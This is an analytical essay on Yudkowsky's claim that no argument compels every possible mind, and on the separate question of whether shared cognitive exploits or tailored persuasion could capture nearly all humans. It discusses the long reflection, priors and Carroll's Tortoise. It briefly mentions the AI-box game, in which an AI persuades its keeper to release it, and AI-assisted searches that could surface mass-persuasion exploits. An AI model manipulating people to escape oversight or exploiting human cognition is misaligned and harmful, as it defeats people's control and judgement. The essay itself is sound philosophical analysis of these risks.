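# Arguments That Would Move Every Possible Mind and Exploits That Would Move Nearly All Humans

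## The two questions and why they are confused

Philosophers have long asked how far argument alone can bring different minds to agree. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask this too, because they may have to deal with minds very unlike their own. These discussions often confuse two questions: whether there is an argument that every possible mind would accept, and whether there is an idea that nearly every living human would accept, for good reasons or bad.

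The first question is whether any argument would move every possible mind, including machines nobody has built and creatures that never evolved. The second is whether anything would move nearly all humans, some eight billion members of one species. There is a good case for answering no to the first, but that doesn't settle the second, because an idea could fail on a vast number of imaginable minds and still work on every person alive. The two are easy to confuse because it is comforting to think that if no argument works on every mind, no doctrine or slogan could fool everybody.

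### Yudkowsky's one-sentence concession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human rationality, briefly distinguished the two questions in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He was arguing against the hope that any sufficiently advanced machine would work out the right morality for itself, so that nobody would need to program it in. He replied that a mind is an entirely physical system, with no inner judge separate from the machinery, and that for any system that accepts an argument, someone could in principle build another that does not. So we cannot explain what makes a claim valid, or a value worth having, by saying that an argument for it would persuade every physically possible mind.

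Yudkowsky then concedes that there might be sequences of arguments that "would compel any neurologically intact human", but he calls this "hardly the same thing from a philosophical perspective". His example is the argument he uses to make people let the AI out of the box. This alludes to a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI shut inside a computer and tries, by conversation alone, to persuade a second person to release it. A footnote to the word "box" reads, in full, "Just kidding." Yudkowsky is taking back only the suggestion that he has such an argument, and he still allows that such arguments might exist.

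Yudkowsky says only "might" in that remark and offers no evidence for it, so it is a conjecture. It is also stronger than the second question requires. He speaks of arguments that would move any intact human, while the question allows any kind of idea and asks only about nearly everyone. If he is right, the answer to the second question could well be yes, but it could also be yes if he is wrong.

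Ordinary language causes much of the confusion between the two questions. "You'll never convince everyone" is a remark about neighbours and relatives, and Yudkowsky's thesis can easily sound like a broader version of it. His opening adds to the confusion by asking about "every possible mind" and then describing the worry that "some people cannot be persuaded even in principle" that the sky is blue. The word "compelling" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an argument ought to convince people or that it does convince them. A difficult proof may be compelling in the first sense to a reader who gets lost halfway and stays unconvinced, while a con artist's patter is compelling only in the second. Yudkowsky means the second sense, and he locates the compulsion in the mind that processes the argument rather than in the argument itself. If what compels a mind depends on how it works, then minds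 that work alike may be open to the same compulsion, which makes the question about humans more pressing.

### Terms

A *possible mind* is any physical system that could evolve or be built and that takes in arguments and forms beliefs or decisions. Jurors are examples, as are chatbots that change their answers when a user points out a mistake. The set of all possible minds, most of which will never exist, is called mind design space, and human minds make up a tiny part of it.

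An *argument* is a set of statements that someone offers as reasons for a conclusion. An example is "The shop shuts at six and it is now twenty past, so there is no point in going." The question about humans uses the broader word "idea" because stories, pictures and experiences also change what people believe. Lukas Gloor's essay on how people might reflect on their values, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, extends "argument" to cover whole sequences of experiences.

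An *exploit* is an input that changes belief or conduct through a flaw in how a mind works, whether or not it also gives a good reason. A price of £9.99 is a small exploit for a shopper who reads the first digit, skims the rest and thinks of the item as costing nine pounds.

Some exploits depend on one person's quirks. A *shared exploit* is a single exploit that works on nearly everyone with the same cognitive architecture, the basic organisation of perception, memory and reasoning that members of a species have in common. Stage magic comes close: when a magician stares at an empty hand, most of the audience looks at it too. *Tailored persuasion* uses different messages chosen to suit different people, as when a canvasser talks about pensions at one door and school places at the next. The distinction matters for the second question because tailored messages could in principle persuade nearly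 everyone of one idea even if no single message works on them all. Proving that no shared exploit exists would therefore not prove that a population is safe.

*Capture* is a lasting state in which a population holds a view it did not reach through good reasons and no longer corrects that view. For example, everyone in a village might believe that a well is cursed. Nobody would drink from it, so nobody would find out that the water is clean, and parents would pass the warning on to their children.

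### Good reasons and flaws

All persuasion works through the brain, so acting on the brain does not by itself make something an exploit. Gloor describes "unfairly persuasive arguments" as ones that appeal to people because they exploit design features of human minds, rather than because they reveal what humans truly want. But following a sound argument also relies on design features, such as a memory that can hold the premises while the reader reaches the conclusion. Persuasion is an exploit when the process that convinces the person does not respond to the merits of the conclusion.

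A rough way to tell an argument from an exploit is to change the facts, keep the presentation the same, and see whether the person's response changes. Someone who was persuaded to wait because the shop shuts late, and who understood the argument, will leave sooner on learning that it shuts at eight. A price ending in 99p is equally tempting whether the goods are a bargain or a swindle. Many real cases combine argument and exploit. A charity appeal may print accurate figures on malaria deaths beside a photograph of one crying child, and a donor moved by both probably couldn't say how much of the gift was due to each.

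This is why a true and valid argument that convinced everyone would not be capture. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose everyone on Earth read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, followed it, and believed the result for the rest of time. They would believe it because they had seen that the premises are true and that the steps work, and anyone who thought they had found a gap could point to it and the others would look. To show capture, one has to know how people came to accept an idea and whether they could still give it up for a good reason, not just how many accept it or for how long. A captured view can also be true. The villagers would still be captured if the water in their well happened to be poisonous, since the poison plays no part in why they believe what they do.

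The person affected may be in a poor position to tell. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many who taste it become willing to give up all their other values to get more. To them, this might feel like becoming convinced of a new morality centred on sweets, while an onlooker would suspect that something had gone wrong in how their values changed.

Values bring a further difficulty. Anyone can test a belief about a well by testing the water, but there may be no comparable test for the morality of the sweet-eaters if, as Gloor thinks likely, there is no single correct morality independent of what people care about. He appeals instead to what a person would value if "perfectly wise and informed", which helps if that person would disown the craving. But Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, point out that if morality has no objective answers, this kind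 of reflection leaves a lot open, including which arguments people should count as persuasive while they reflect. The distinction between a good reason and a flaw is therefore much clearer in arithmetic than in ethics. This is a problem because the second question gets most of its importance from a proposal for a very long public argument about ethics.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity, once it is safe from immediate catastrophe, should deliberate about its values for a long time before it makes choices it cannot undo, such as how to settle other planets or how far to alter the human body. They call this period the *long reflection*. Ord presented the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that it would be the second step of humanity's strategy, after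 lasting safety from existential risk, and could take centuries, during which people could join the public conversation or get on with other projects. Ord asks that people be confident enough in the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step, but they need not finish reflecting before they act. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion suggests a million years. He has since loosened the proposal. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he treats the long reflection as one way among others for a society to put itself on track for a very good future. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he adds that with superintelligent AI doing the thinking,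 the process might not take very long in calendar time.

The risk depends on how many ideas people consider, so a shorter reflection is not necessarily safer. A few years of intensive machine-assisted thought could cover as many ideas as several slow centuries. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new idea independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being a bad one that could permanently win over nearly everyone. A population that considers a million ideas then has about a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one such idea. The good ideas it accepted earlier give limited protection, because people can still revise those but, by supposition, would stop revising once they accepted the bad one.

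Moorhouse and MacAskill include something close to this among what they call "blockers", ways a society could miss a very good future even though its members would have agreed on the right values under better conditions. They suggest that an idea might spread so effectively that merely considering it makes a person highly likely to adopt it. It might also discourage further change, until people cannot escape it. They compare such ideas to "epistemic black holes", a phrase that Maarten Boudry and Steije Hofhuis's *On Epistemic Black Holes* (2023) uses more narrowly, for belief systems about hidden agents who deliberately evade detection. Someone who believes in such a conspiracy expects to find no evidence of it, so finding none doesn't weaken the belief. This explains how a belief can retain its believers, but not how it could win over nearly everyone who hears it. Moorhouse and MacAskill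 raise that second possibility without giving an example.

They also give a reason for doubt. People often fail to respond even to arguments that would change their minds if they had vastly more time and intelligence. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2,500 BCE. Today this probably slows the spread of bad ideas as well as good ones. A long reflection would give people more time, and perhaps more intelligence, so both could spread faster.

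Gloor also warns about reflection in which people ask an AI assistant for arguments that persuade many people, because that search would turn up any shared exploits along with good arguments. He thinks people could avoid this in theory but might struggle to in practice. In MacAskill's 2018 sketch, AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans judge what is right and wrong, at least at first. Leaving that judgement to humans is a sensible guard against a machine that decides wrongly for everyone, but a much weaker one against a shared exploit, which would act on the same human judgement.

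The participants also could not rely on their own agreement as a sign that all was well. In another interview in MichaelA's collection, Ord hopes for a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept. MacAskill expects that, if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, and says that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that there is one. Lasting agreement may be the best sign of success available to the participants, but a captured population would show the same lasting agreement.

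## Why no argument moves every possible mind

Yudkowsky's thesis is that for every argument, at least one possible mind rejects it. That mind can differ from argument to argument, so he does not need to show that a single mind could reject them all. He also makes no claim about how common such minds are. He supports the thesis by counting possible minds and then, much more persuasively, by explaining how to build a mind that rejects a given argument.

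### Counting minds

The count first appeared in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which Yudkowsky published the day before *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. It covers only minds that can be fully specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and a trillion of them take up 125 gigabytes. There are 2 to the power of a trillion different strings of that length, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, because a single exception refutes it, while a claim that at least one of them has some feature has that many chances to be true. The claim that every mind accepts a particular argument is of the first kind, so it looks hopeless.

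The count assumes that each of N minds independently has a probability p of rejecting the argument. The probability that none of them rejects it is then (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Even if p were one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), pN would still have about 300 billion digits, and the chance of unanimity would be practically zero.

But all this assumes that p is above zero. Someone who believes in a universally compelling argument thinks that p is exactly zero for that argument, because something in the nature of thinking guarantees assent. If they are right, the size of N makes no difference, just as doubling a whole number always gives an even number even though there are infinitely many whole numbers. Pointing out that most claims about all minds are false doesn't help much either, because this claim could be an exception, as 2 is an exception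 among prime numbers in being even.

The count also includes strings of bits that describe nothing capable of thought. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay in 2008 suspected that minds are very sparse even among designs that experts take seriously. For example, the commenter thought there might be no minds at all among programs built from symbolic logic, once the favourite approach in AI. This is a smaller problem, because even if only one string in a googol described a mind, the count would lose only a hundred of its 300 billion digits.

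Yudkowsky writes only that the number of possible minds "would seem to argue" for his thesis. In the earlier essay he says that mind design space contains a mind with almost any "logically consistent" property. An opponent can accept this but deny that understanding a flawless argument and still rejecting it is logically consistent. To answer that objection, Yudkowsky has to describe a mind that understands such an argument and rejects it.

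### Building a mind that says no

For any mind that accepts an argument, a second could be built that rejects it. A mind is a physical system, so something physical happens in it when it accepts an argument. In Yudkowsky's example, a transistor, a tiny electronic switch, outputs +3 volts at the moment of assent. A second machine is identical except for a trapdoor under the transistor with a little grey man behind it. At the right moment he climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which stands for dissent. This machine also obeys the laws of physics. It receives the same argument and goes through the same steps, but ends by rejecting it.

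For the argument to succeed anyway, something would have to stop the grey man. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the machine, appearing and strangling the grey man because the argument is so compelling. She stands for an inner judge that could read the program, find it foolish and overrule it. Yudkowsky denies that any such judge exists. A programmer could write a machine that inspects its own code and rejects parts of it, but the inspection would also be part of the program, and another programmer could write it differently.

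This argument needs no astronomical numbers. Two machines are enough, and the recipe works for whatever argument one starts with. (If no mind at all accepts an argument, it was never universal.)

Yudkowsky's grey man may intervene too late. A machine whose last transistor flips might still believe the conclusion and merely announce that it doesn't. To get real dissent, the builder has to interfere earlier, so that the machine goes on to reason and act as if the conclusion were false. Nothing seems to prevent this, because a mind must hold its acceptance of a claim in some physical state, and a builder could make that state different.

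A harder objection is that the grey man isn't part of the mind. One of the 2008 commenters imagined a computer copy of themselves connected to a voice recogniser. Whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue, the recogniser resets the copy to the state it was once in after being asked whether the sky is green. The commenter would call the copy a mind and the recogniser a device outside it. That seems fair, and the grey man is just as clearly outside the mind he acts on. One could disguise this by spreading his work across thousands of connections, so that no separate part remained, but it is more convincing to find minds that reject an argument because of the way they ordinarily think.

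### Five balls from a barrel

Yudkowsky describes two minds that have each seen four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel. One gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red, and the other gives 2/7. Both obey Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. Each mind takes the probability it gave beforehand to those five draws followed by a red ball, and divides it by the probability it gave beforehand to the five draws. These starting probabilities are the mind's *prior*.

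The mind that answers 5/7 knows nothing about the mixture and treats every proportion of red as equally likely. Under that assumption, the division simplifies to Laplace's rule of succession (Zabell, 1989), which says that after r red balls in m draws, the probability of another red is (r + 1)/(m + 2). With four reds in five draws, that is 5/7.

Yudkowsky does not say what the other mind believes about the barrel, but an urn example in his older essay *Inductive Bias* suggests one possibility. Suppose this mind is certain that the barrel started with six red balls and six white, and that nobody puts a ball back. After the five draws, two red balls and five white ones remain, so the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7. Each red ball drawn makes this mind less confident that the next will be red, and the first mind more confident.

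A third mind treats every possible sequence of colours as equally likely. The table shows the arithmetic for draws in the order red, red, red, red, white.

| What the mind believes beforehand | Probability of the five draws | Probability of the five draws and then red | Probability of red next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proportion of red is equally likely | 1/30 | 1/42 | 5/7 |
| Six red and six white, none put back | 1/44 | 1/154 | 2/7 |
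| Every sequence of colours is equally likely | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/2 |

All three minds gave the first ball a one-half probability of being red and then did the same division correctly, and none of them has a grey man inside it.

The third mind is the only one that learns nothing, though it looks like the impartial one. It would still answer one half after a thousand red balls. A mind needs some assumptions before it can learn from anything, and Yudkowsky says that removing them all would leave a rock. According to him, many philosophers complain that Bayesian reasoning must be arbitrary because a suitable prior can lead from the same evidence to any conclusion. He thinks they are imagining an ideal student who has no assumptions at all and whom a good enough argument would convince.

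More evidence would bring many such minds to agree. If the barrel held only six red balls, nobody could draw a seventh, so a seventh red ball would make the second mind switch to the first mind's view, provided it had given that view even a small probability. People who disagree about what a barrel contains can reasonably hope for this. But more evidence can't produce an argument that moves every possible mind, because any argument contains a limited amount of evidence, and for any limited amount one can describe a mind whose prior is strong enough to withstand it.

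### The Tortoise's refusal

The minds at the barrel start from different beliefs but agree on how to reason from them. Lewis Carroll, a mathematician and the author of the *Alice* books, imagined a reader who refuses to accept the reasoning itself. His short comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895. It drew no reply in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

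The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them, and he challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles answers that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if", which Achilles should write down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says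 there are several million more to come.

Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as one more premise. The Tortoise accepts every premise he offers but never draws the conclusion. In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky says the Tortoise lacks a process, one that adds Y to a mind's beliefs when it believes X and believes that X implies Y. Without that process, more premises have no more effect than they would on a rock. A written instruction to draw the conclusion doesn't help either, since something has to carry it out.

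Yudkowsky applies the same point to action, using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the railway tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It can conclude that pulling this toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing, unless it is built to do what it believes is fuzzle. Proving to it that minds which do fuzzle things are themselves more fuzzle wouldn't make it act. The same holds if "fuzzle" is replaced with "right". A moral argument meant to change conduct can therefore fail because the listener doesn't draw the conclusion, or because the listener draws it and doesn't act on it.

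One reader objected under the essay that a mind would then need a second process telling it to run the first, and a third to run the second, which is the same regress as in Achilles's notebook. That would follow if a process were a kind of instruction, but a process runs without being told to, as water runs downhill. A better objection came from a commenter who pointed out that even if every mind must start somewhere, this does not show that it has started in the right place. Yudkowsky's account explains why nobody can argue a rock into thinking, but it does not establish which rules of inference are good.

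Yudkowsky's conclusion that compulsion is a property of minds and not of arguments is slightly too strong. The same mind accepts some arguments and rejects others, so whether an argument compels depends on both the argument and the listener, just as whether something dissolves depends on both the substance and the liquid. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and sand dissolves in neither. The thesis that no argument moves every possible mind only requires that the listener matters, since for any argument we can change the listener to one that rejects it.

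### Only rational minds

One of the first commenters in 2008 wondered who had ever believed that an argument could move every possible mind, since we meet irrational people every day. The commenter thought the view worth attacking was that some arguments would compel any sufficiently rational mind. A teacher who calls Euclid's proof compelling for everyone means everyone who is able to follow it.

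Phil Goetz, another commenter, developed this objection. He thought Yudkowsky was using "mind" for almost anything a computer could calculate, when it should mean something that controls an agent pursuing goals in the real world. Acting in the world limits how such an agent can reason. If it knows that the ice is thin and that thin ice won't bear its weight, it needs to conclude that this ice will break. Having to look after itself and compete with others for resources limits it further. Goetz suggested that sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than humans do.

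There may well be a small core of inference that everything worth calling a mind performs at least some of the time. Even Carroll's Tortoise supports this up to a point. He must reason constantly to keep Achilles busy, as when he works out that he need not grant Z until he has granted the latest "if". A creature that never drew any conclusion could not hold up its end of the conversation. Like a rock, it could not take in arguments, so it would not be a possible mind.

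The objector risks arguing in a circle. Yudkowsky points out in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that one can always declare that whatever thinks differently is "by definition" not a mind. Similarly, if "rational" means "accepts good arguments such as this one", the claim that every rational mind accepts this argument is true but uninformative. The objector needs a test of rationality that is defined without reference to the argument, such as staying alive or predicting events well.

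Tests like these rule out minds that refuse to infer anything, but they are much less effective at ruling out a mind that refuses on a single topic. A creature that reasons well about everything except whether there are infinitely many primes will find food and avoid thin ice as reliably as others do. Some blind spots might even help. For example, a courtier who cannot follow the case against the king may outlive one who can. So a mind with a blind spot can survive comfortably, provided the blind spot only affects questions where little depends on the answer or where the wrong answer is safer.

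The barrel example is also a problem for this objection. If being rational means keeping to Bayes's rule, the mind that answers 2/7 is rational. If it also means having a sensible prior, somebody has to say which priors are sensible. The objector could let the minds bet on real barrels and see which ones lose money. But the mind that answers 5/7 loses money where merchants always pack barrels half red and half white, and the mind that answers 2/7 loses money where the mixture could be anything. Success then depends on where a mind lives, and the set of all possible minds includes minds suited to very different places.

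The restricted claim is therefore plausible for basic logic and for some ability to learn from experience, but it gets weaker for subjects where being wrong is less likely to hurt a mind. It doesn't refute the original thesis, which was about all possible minds, but it does weaken the use Yudkowsky makes of that thesis. His opponents, who expect an advanced machine to discover morality for itself, are thinking of machines produced by competent research. As another commenter put it, programmers will build in the assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable, rather than pick a design at random. The grey man is a poor answer to these opponents. "Fuzzle" is a better one, because a machine could be excellent at logic and prediction, and know everything people believe about right and wrong, without being built to act on that knowledge.

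*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes the survival objection in evolutionary terms. It argues against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The essay accepts that strange minds are possible and that no argument could compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, but argues that some minds are more likely to last than others. For example, as its understanding of physics deepened, a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in terms of the new physics. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have this extra work and, according to the essay, would tend to win. The essay predicts that this competition would favour ever greater intelligence, but does not claim that it would favour human morality.

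It is uncertain whether selection works this way. The essay lists observations that would count against the idea, such as capable systems keeping their original narrow goals as their picture of the world changes, but it reports no experiments. Even on the essay's own account, a machine with a foolish goal might win early and then suppress all competition. A commenter added that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might too. Even if the essay is right, it does not supply a universally compelling argument, because a mind that loses out to its rivals has not been persuaded. Selection could leave only minds that agree, but minds that disagree would still be possible.

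### Arithmetic is in the same position

The thesis applies to mathematics and science as much as to morality. The grey man can flip a machine's assent to "two and two make four" as easily as its assent to "cruelty is wrong", the barrel example is about scientific prediction, and the Tortoise rejects a step in geometry. People sometimes cite the thesis as proof that morality is arbitrary, arguing that there can be no moral truth if no moral argument could convince every mind. By that reasoning, mathematics and physics would be arbitrary too. Hardly anyone accepts that, and there is no need to, because a mind that held out against all the evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun would not alter the Earth's path.

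Yudkowsky applies the thesis to validity and objectivity as well as to worth. It is therefore no more of a problem for moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, than for astronomers, though it doesn't show that the realists are right. Astronomers can also point out that minds that depend on predicting eclipses will tend to end up with similar astronomy, however they began. A realist who wanted to make a similar argument about ethics would have to explain what happens to minds that get ethics wrong.

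*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* (2026) overlooks this difference. The essay defines a moral endpoint as a view that allows no further progress by its own standards, and asks whether a civilisation that kept improving its ideas could reach only one. It grants that reality limits the possibilities somewhat, since people who pay attention will drop policies that keep failing. But it says that finding only one endpoint would be surprising, based on a suspicion that no arguments are universally compelling. The same reasoning would imply multiple endpoints in arithmetic, where no arguments are universally compelling either, yet few people expect advanced civilisations to disagree about multiplication.

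The essay makes a better case with an example. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might consistently conclude that it would be best if there were no life anywhere. Someone else might conclude that the universe should be full of happy creatures, because life's joys outweigh its sorrows. If both views could survive any amount of further learning and reflection, that process would have at least two endpoints. The essay suggests that some disagreements of this kind would last, but offers no argument that this one would.

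## What that result leaves open about humans

Three claims about people are easy to mistake for Yudkowsky's thesis or its opposite, but the thesis leaves them largely open.

### Four claims

The letter *a* stands for any argument, story or picture that might persuade people of one particular conclusion, such as that a town should sell its library. M is the set of all possible minds. H is the set of living humans old enough to follow an argument, about eight billion people, all of whom are also in M. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

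1. Yudkowsky's thesis: for every argument, some possible mind rejects it. (∀a ∃m ∈ M: m rejects a)
2. The holdout claim: for every argument, some human rejects it. (∀a ∃h ∈ H: h rejects a)
3. The single-argument claim: some argument moves at least a share s of humans. (∃a: a moves at least s × |H| members of H, where |H| is the number of humans)
4. The tailoring claim: for every human, some argument moves that person. (∀h ∈ H ∃a: a moves h) A weaker version says this only of nearly every human.

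A shared exploit would make the single-argument claim true for a high value of s, but so would a sound proof that nearly everyone followed.

Now suppose that only four minds exist, three townspeople and a machine, and that there are only three arguments for selling the library.

| | The sale would save money | The building is unsafe | A clinic needs the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | accepts | accepts | accepts |
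| Ben | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Carla | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The machine | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Yudkowsky's thesis is true in this case because the machine rejects every argument. The holdout claim is false because no human rejects any argument. The single-argument claim is true, even if s is 100 per cent, and so is the tailoring claim. The thesis therefore doesn't imply the holdout claim or rule out the other two. The holdout claim does imply the thesis, because humans are possible minds. If some human rejects every argument put to the species, then some possible mind does too.

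Suppose instead that Ana cares only about money, Ben only about safety and Carla only about the clinic. A different argument moves each of them, so the tailoring claim is true, but no argument moves more than one person in three. The tailoring claim therefore doesn't imply that a single argument would move everyone. The machine still rejects every argument, so Yudkowsky's thesis is true here too.

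### Why "all" is the wrong target

Someone could accept this and still expect a few people to refuse any given argument. They would almost certainly be right, even if the argument persuaded nearly everyone else. Suppose each of eight billion people has a 0.001 chance of refusing the most persuasive argument in the world, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.999 to the power of eight billion, which begins with a decimal point and about three and a half million zeros. About eight million people would refuse, give or take a few thousand, and the argument would move the other 99.9 per cent of humanity.

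Whether an argument gets unanimous agreement depends heavily on how many people hear it. An argument that persuades 99.9 per cent of people would win over all twelve members of a jury nearly 99 per cent of the time, and everyone in an audience of 700 about half the time. To have an even chance of winning over all eight billion people, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. These figures assume that people decide independently. Real people influence one another, but one stubborn person whom others don't influence is enough to prevent unanimity.

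In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky allows that something might compel any "neurologically intact" human, which excludes some people who might refuse. That is reasonable if someone defines "intact" before trying the argument. Otherwise, anyone who refuses can be classed as not intact, and the claim is as circular as the one about rational minds.

A survey could not confirm unanimity either. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys* collects examples of the absurd answers that a small share of people give pollsters because they are bored, joking or confused. The name comes from a poll in which 4 per cent agreed that lizard people rule the Earth. If 4 per cent of respondents always gave the perverse answer, an idea that everyone accepted would score 96 per cent. *Lizardmen are Not Constant* points out that the share varies with the type of survey. It imagines an open online poll in which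 4 per cent call the Earth flat although only 0.5 per cent of people believe it, so about seven in eight of those answers would be noise. A few per cent of respondents rejecting an idea is therefore weak evidence that anyone really rejects it.

The value of s that matters depends on what the refusers can still do. A bare majority can win a referendum, but in a long reflection the refusers could change the outcome if they got a hearing and reopened the question. If eight million of them lived in one country, they would have their own universities, newspapers and government, but if they were spread evenly over the world, there would be twenty in a town of 20,000, and many of them might never meet.

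### Ten arguments instead of one

Tailored persuasion can reach nearly everyone even with fairly weak arguments. Suppose a campaign has ten arguments for selling the library, and each has a 0.3 chance of moving any given person, independently of the rest. A person resists all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8 per cent. The campaign can therefore win over about 97 per cent of people, although each argument moves only about 30 per cent. If s, the share of people who must be moved, is 90 per cent and these are the only arguments, the weaker tailoring claim holds without the single-argument claim.

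To do this well, the campaign has to know which argument suits which person, or try all ten on everybody. Trying all ten may backfire, because somebody who has just heard three bad arguments may not listen to a fourth.

If the ten arguments didn't interfere with each other, the campaign could print them all in one pamphlet. That pamphlet would be a single message that moved 97 per cent of its readers, so the single-argument claim would be true. The difference between a shared exploit and tailored persuasion therefore depends partly on how well messages combine, and many combine badly. For example, a candidate can promise higher rents to landlords and lower rents to tenants only while the two groups don't compare leaflets. This is a reason to worry more about private messages than public ones, since a persuader who has to address everyone at once can't use contradictory arguments.

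The figure of 2.8 per cent also assumes that someone who resists one argument is as likely as anybody else to accept the next. Suppose instead that a fifth of people resist every argument, while each argument still moves 30 per cent of the whole population. Each person in the other four-fifths must then accept any given argument with probability 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Of those people, 0.625^10, or about 0.9 per cent, resist all ten. Together with the fifth who resist everything, they make up about 21 per cent of the population, or 1.7 billion people instead of about 230 million. An experimenter who tested each argument on different people would find the same 30 per cent success rate in both populations and couldn't tell them apart.

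The next table shows how many people hold out when the campaign improves its arguments or doubles their number.

| | Ten arguments, each moving 30% | Ten arguments, each moving 40% | Twenty arguments, each moving 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally persuadable | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| A fifth of people resist everything | 20.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Whether the same people resist every argument matters more than how strong any one argument is. Better arguments, or more of them, persuade most of the remaining holdouts if everyone is equally persuadable, but make little difference if a fifth of people resist everything.

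The pattern can also favour the persuader. Four arguments that each move a different quarter of the population will together move everyone, whereas four independent arguments of the same strength would leave about 32 per cent unmoved. A campaign that finds out who resisted its last message and writes the next one for them is aiming for the first outcome.

Some people could plausibly refuse a whole class of arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, defends doing so. Its author once read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic rewriting of ancient history, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. It helped to read several other cranks, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. The author now responds to such theories by agreeing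 that the argument makes sense and refusing to change position. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence of truth. Someone with this policy resists all ten of a campaign's arguments for the same reason, however good each one is.

The essay calls this habit a useful social safety valve, but it is an unreliable defence against a shared exploit. People use it against ideas that sound weird, and what sounds weird depends on where they grew up. The essay notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. An exploit that flattered what everyone already believed might never trigger the habit. The habit also blocks good arguments, and the essay says the people who lack it are the ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. In a captured population, the habit would protect the captured view from correction. The essay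 doesn't estimate how many people resist in this way, so the figure of a fifth is only an illustration.

### What the thesis does to the odds

Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared exploit exists should still think so after learning that Yudkowsky's thesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes a standard view on which evidence is neutral if it leaves a hypothesis's probability unchanged, and the thesis is neutral in this way. Every argument has a possible refuser whether or not a shared exploit exists, since even if one does, somebody could in principle build a mind that rejects it. If T is the thesis and S is the existence of a shared exploit, P(T | S) and P(T | not S) are both 1, so by Bayes's rule P(S | T) = P(S).

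There is a small exception for people who had thought a universally compelling argument might exist. Such an argument would move every human, so ruling it out removes one way the single-argument claim could have been true. Suppose someone gave a universally compelling argument a 1 per cent chance and thought that, if there was none, there was still a 20 per cent chance that something else would move nearly all humans. Their total for the single-argument claim was 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or 20.8 per cent. On learning that no universally compelling argument exists, they should lower it to 20 per cent. The fall can never be larger than the chance they had given to the universal argument. Their view of exploits may not change at all, because an argument that moved every mind might have done so by being a good one.

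The huge numbers in Yudkowsky's count don't apply to people either. A claim about all living humans has only about eight billion chances to fail, or roughly 2 to the power of 33, and those chances aren't independent, because human brains develop from very similar genes. The vast number of possible minds is also no reason to expect much variety among humans. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* shows all of humanity as one tiny dot on its map of possible minds, and Yudkowsky's reason is that members of a sexually reproducing species can't be too different from one another.

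A fact changes the odds that a shared exploit exists only if it is more likely, or less likely, when one exists than when none does. It would be a reason to raise the odds if a single advertisement worked equally well in forty countries, even on people who knew how it worked, and a reason to lower them if every message that worked on some people put others off.

### Minds that could check ours

The thesis implies that no exploit is irresistible in principle, which is some comfort. People might train themselves to resist one, or build machines that do. A mind that resists the exploit could serve as an *outside check*, testing a claim without relying on the judgement in doubt, as a ruler tests how long a line looks. A machine unaffected by Gloor's irresistible sweet could warn people before they tasted it.

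But a useful checker would have to reject bad arguments it had never seen and still accept good ones, and the thesis doesn't show that any machine could do both. Yudkowsky's machine with the little grey man inside rejects whatever its builder chose, whether that is a sound proof or a swindle. The thesis also allows a different mind to resist each exploit, so it doesn't imply that any one machine could resist exploits its builders hadn't foreseen.

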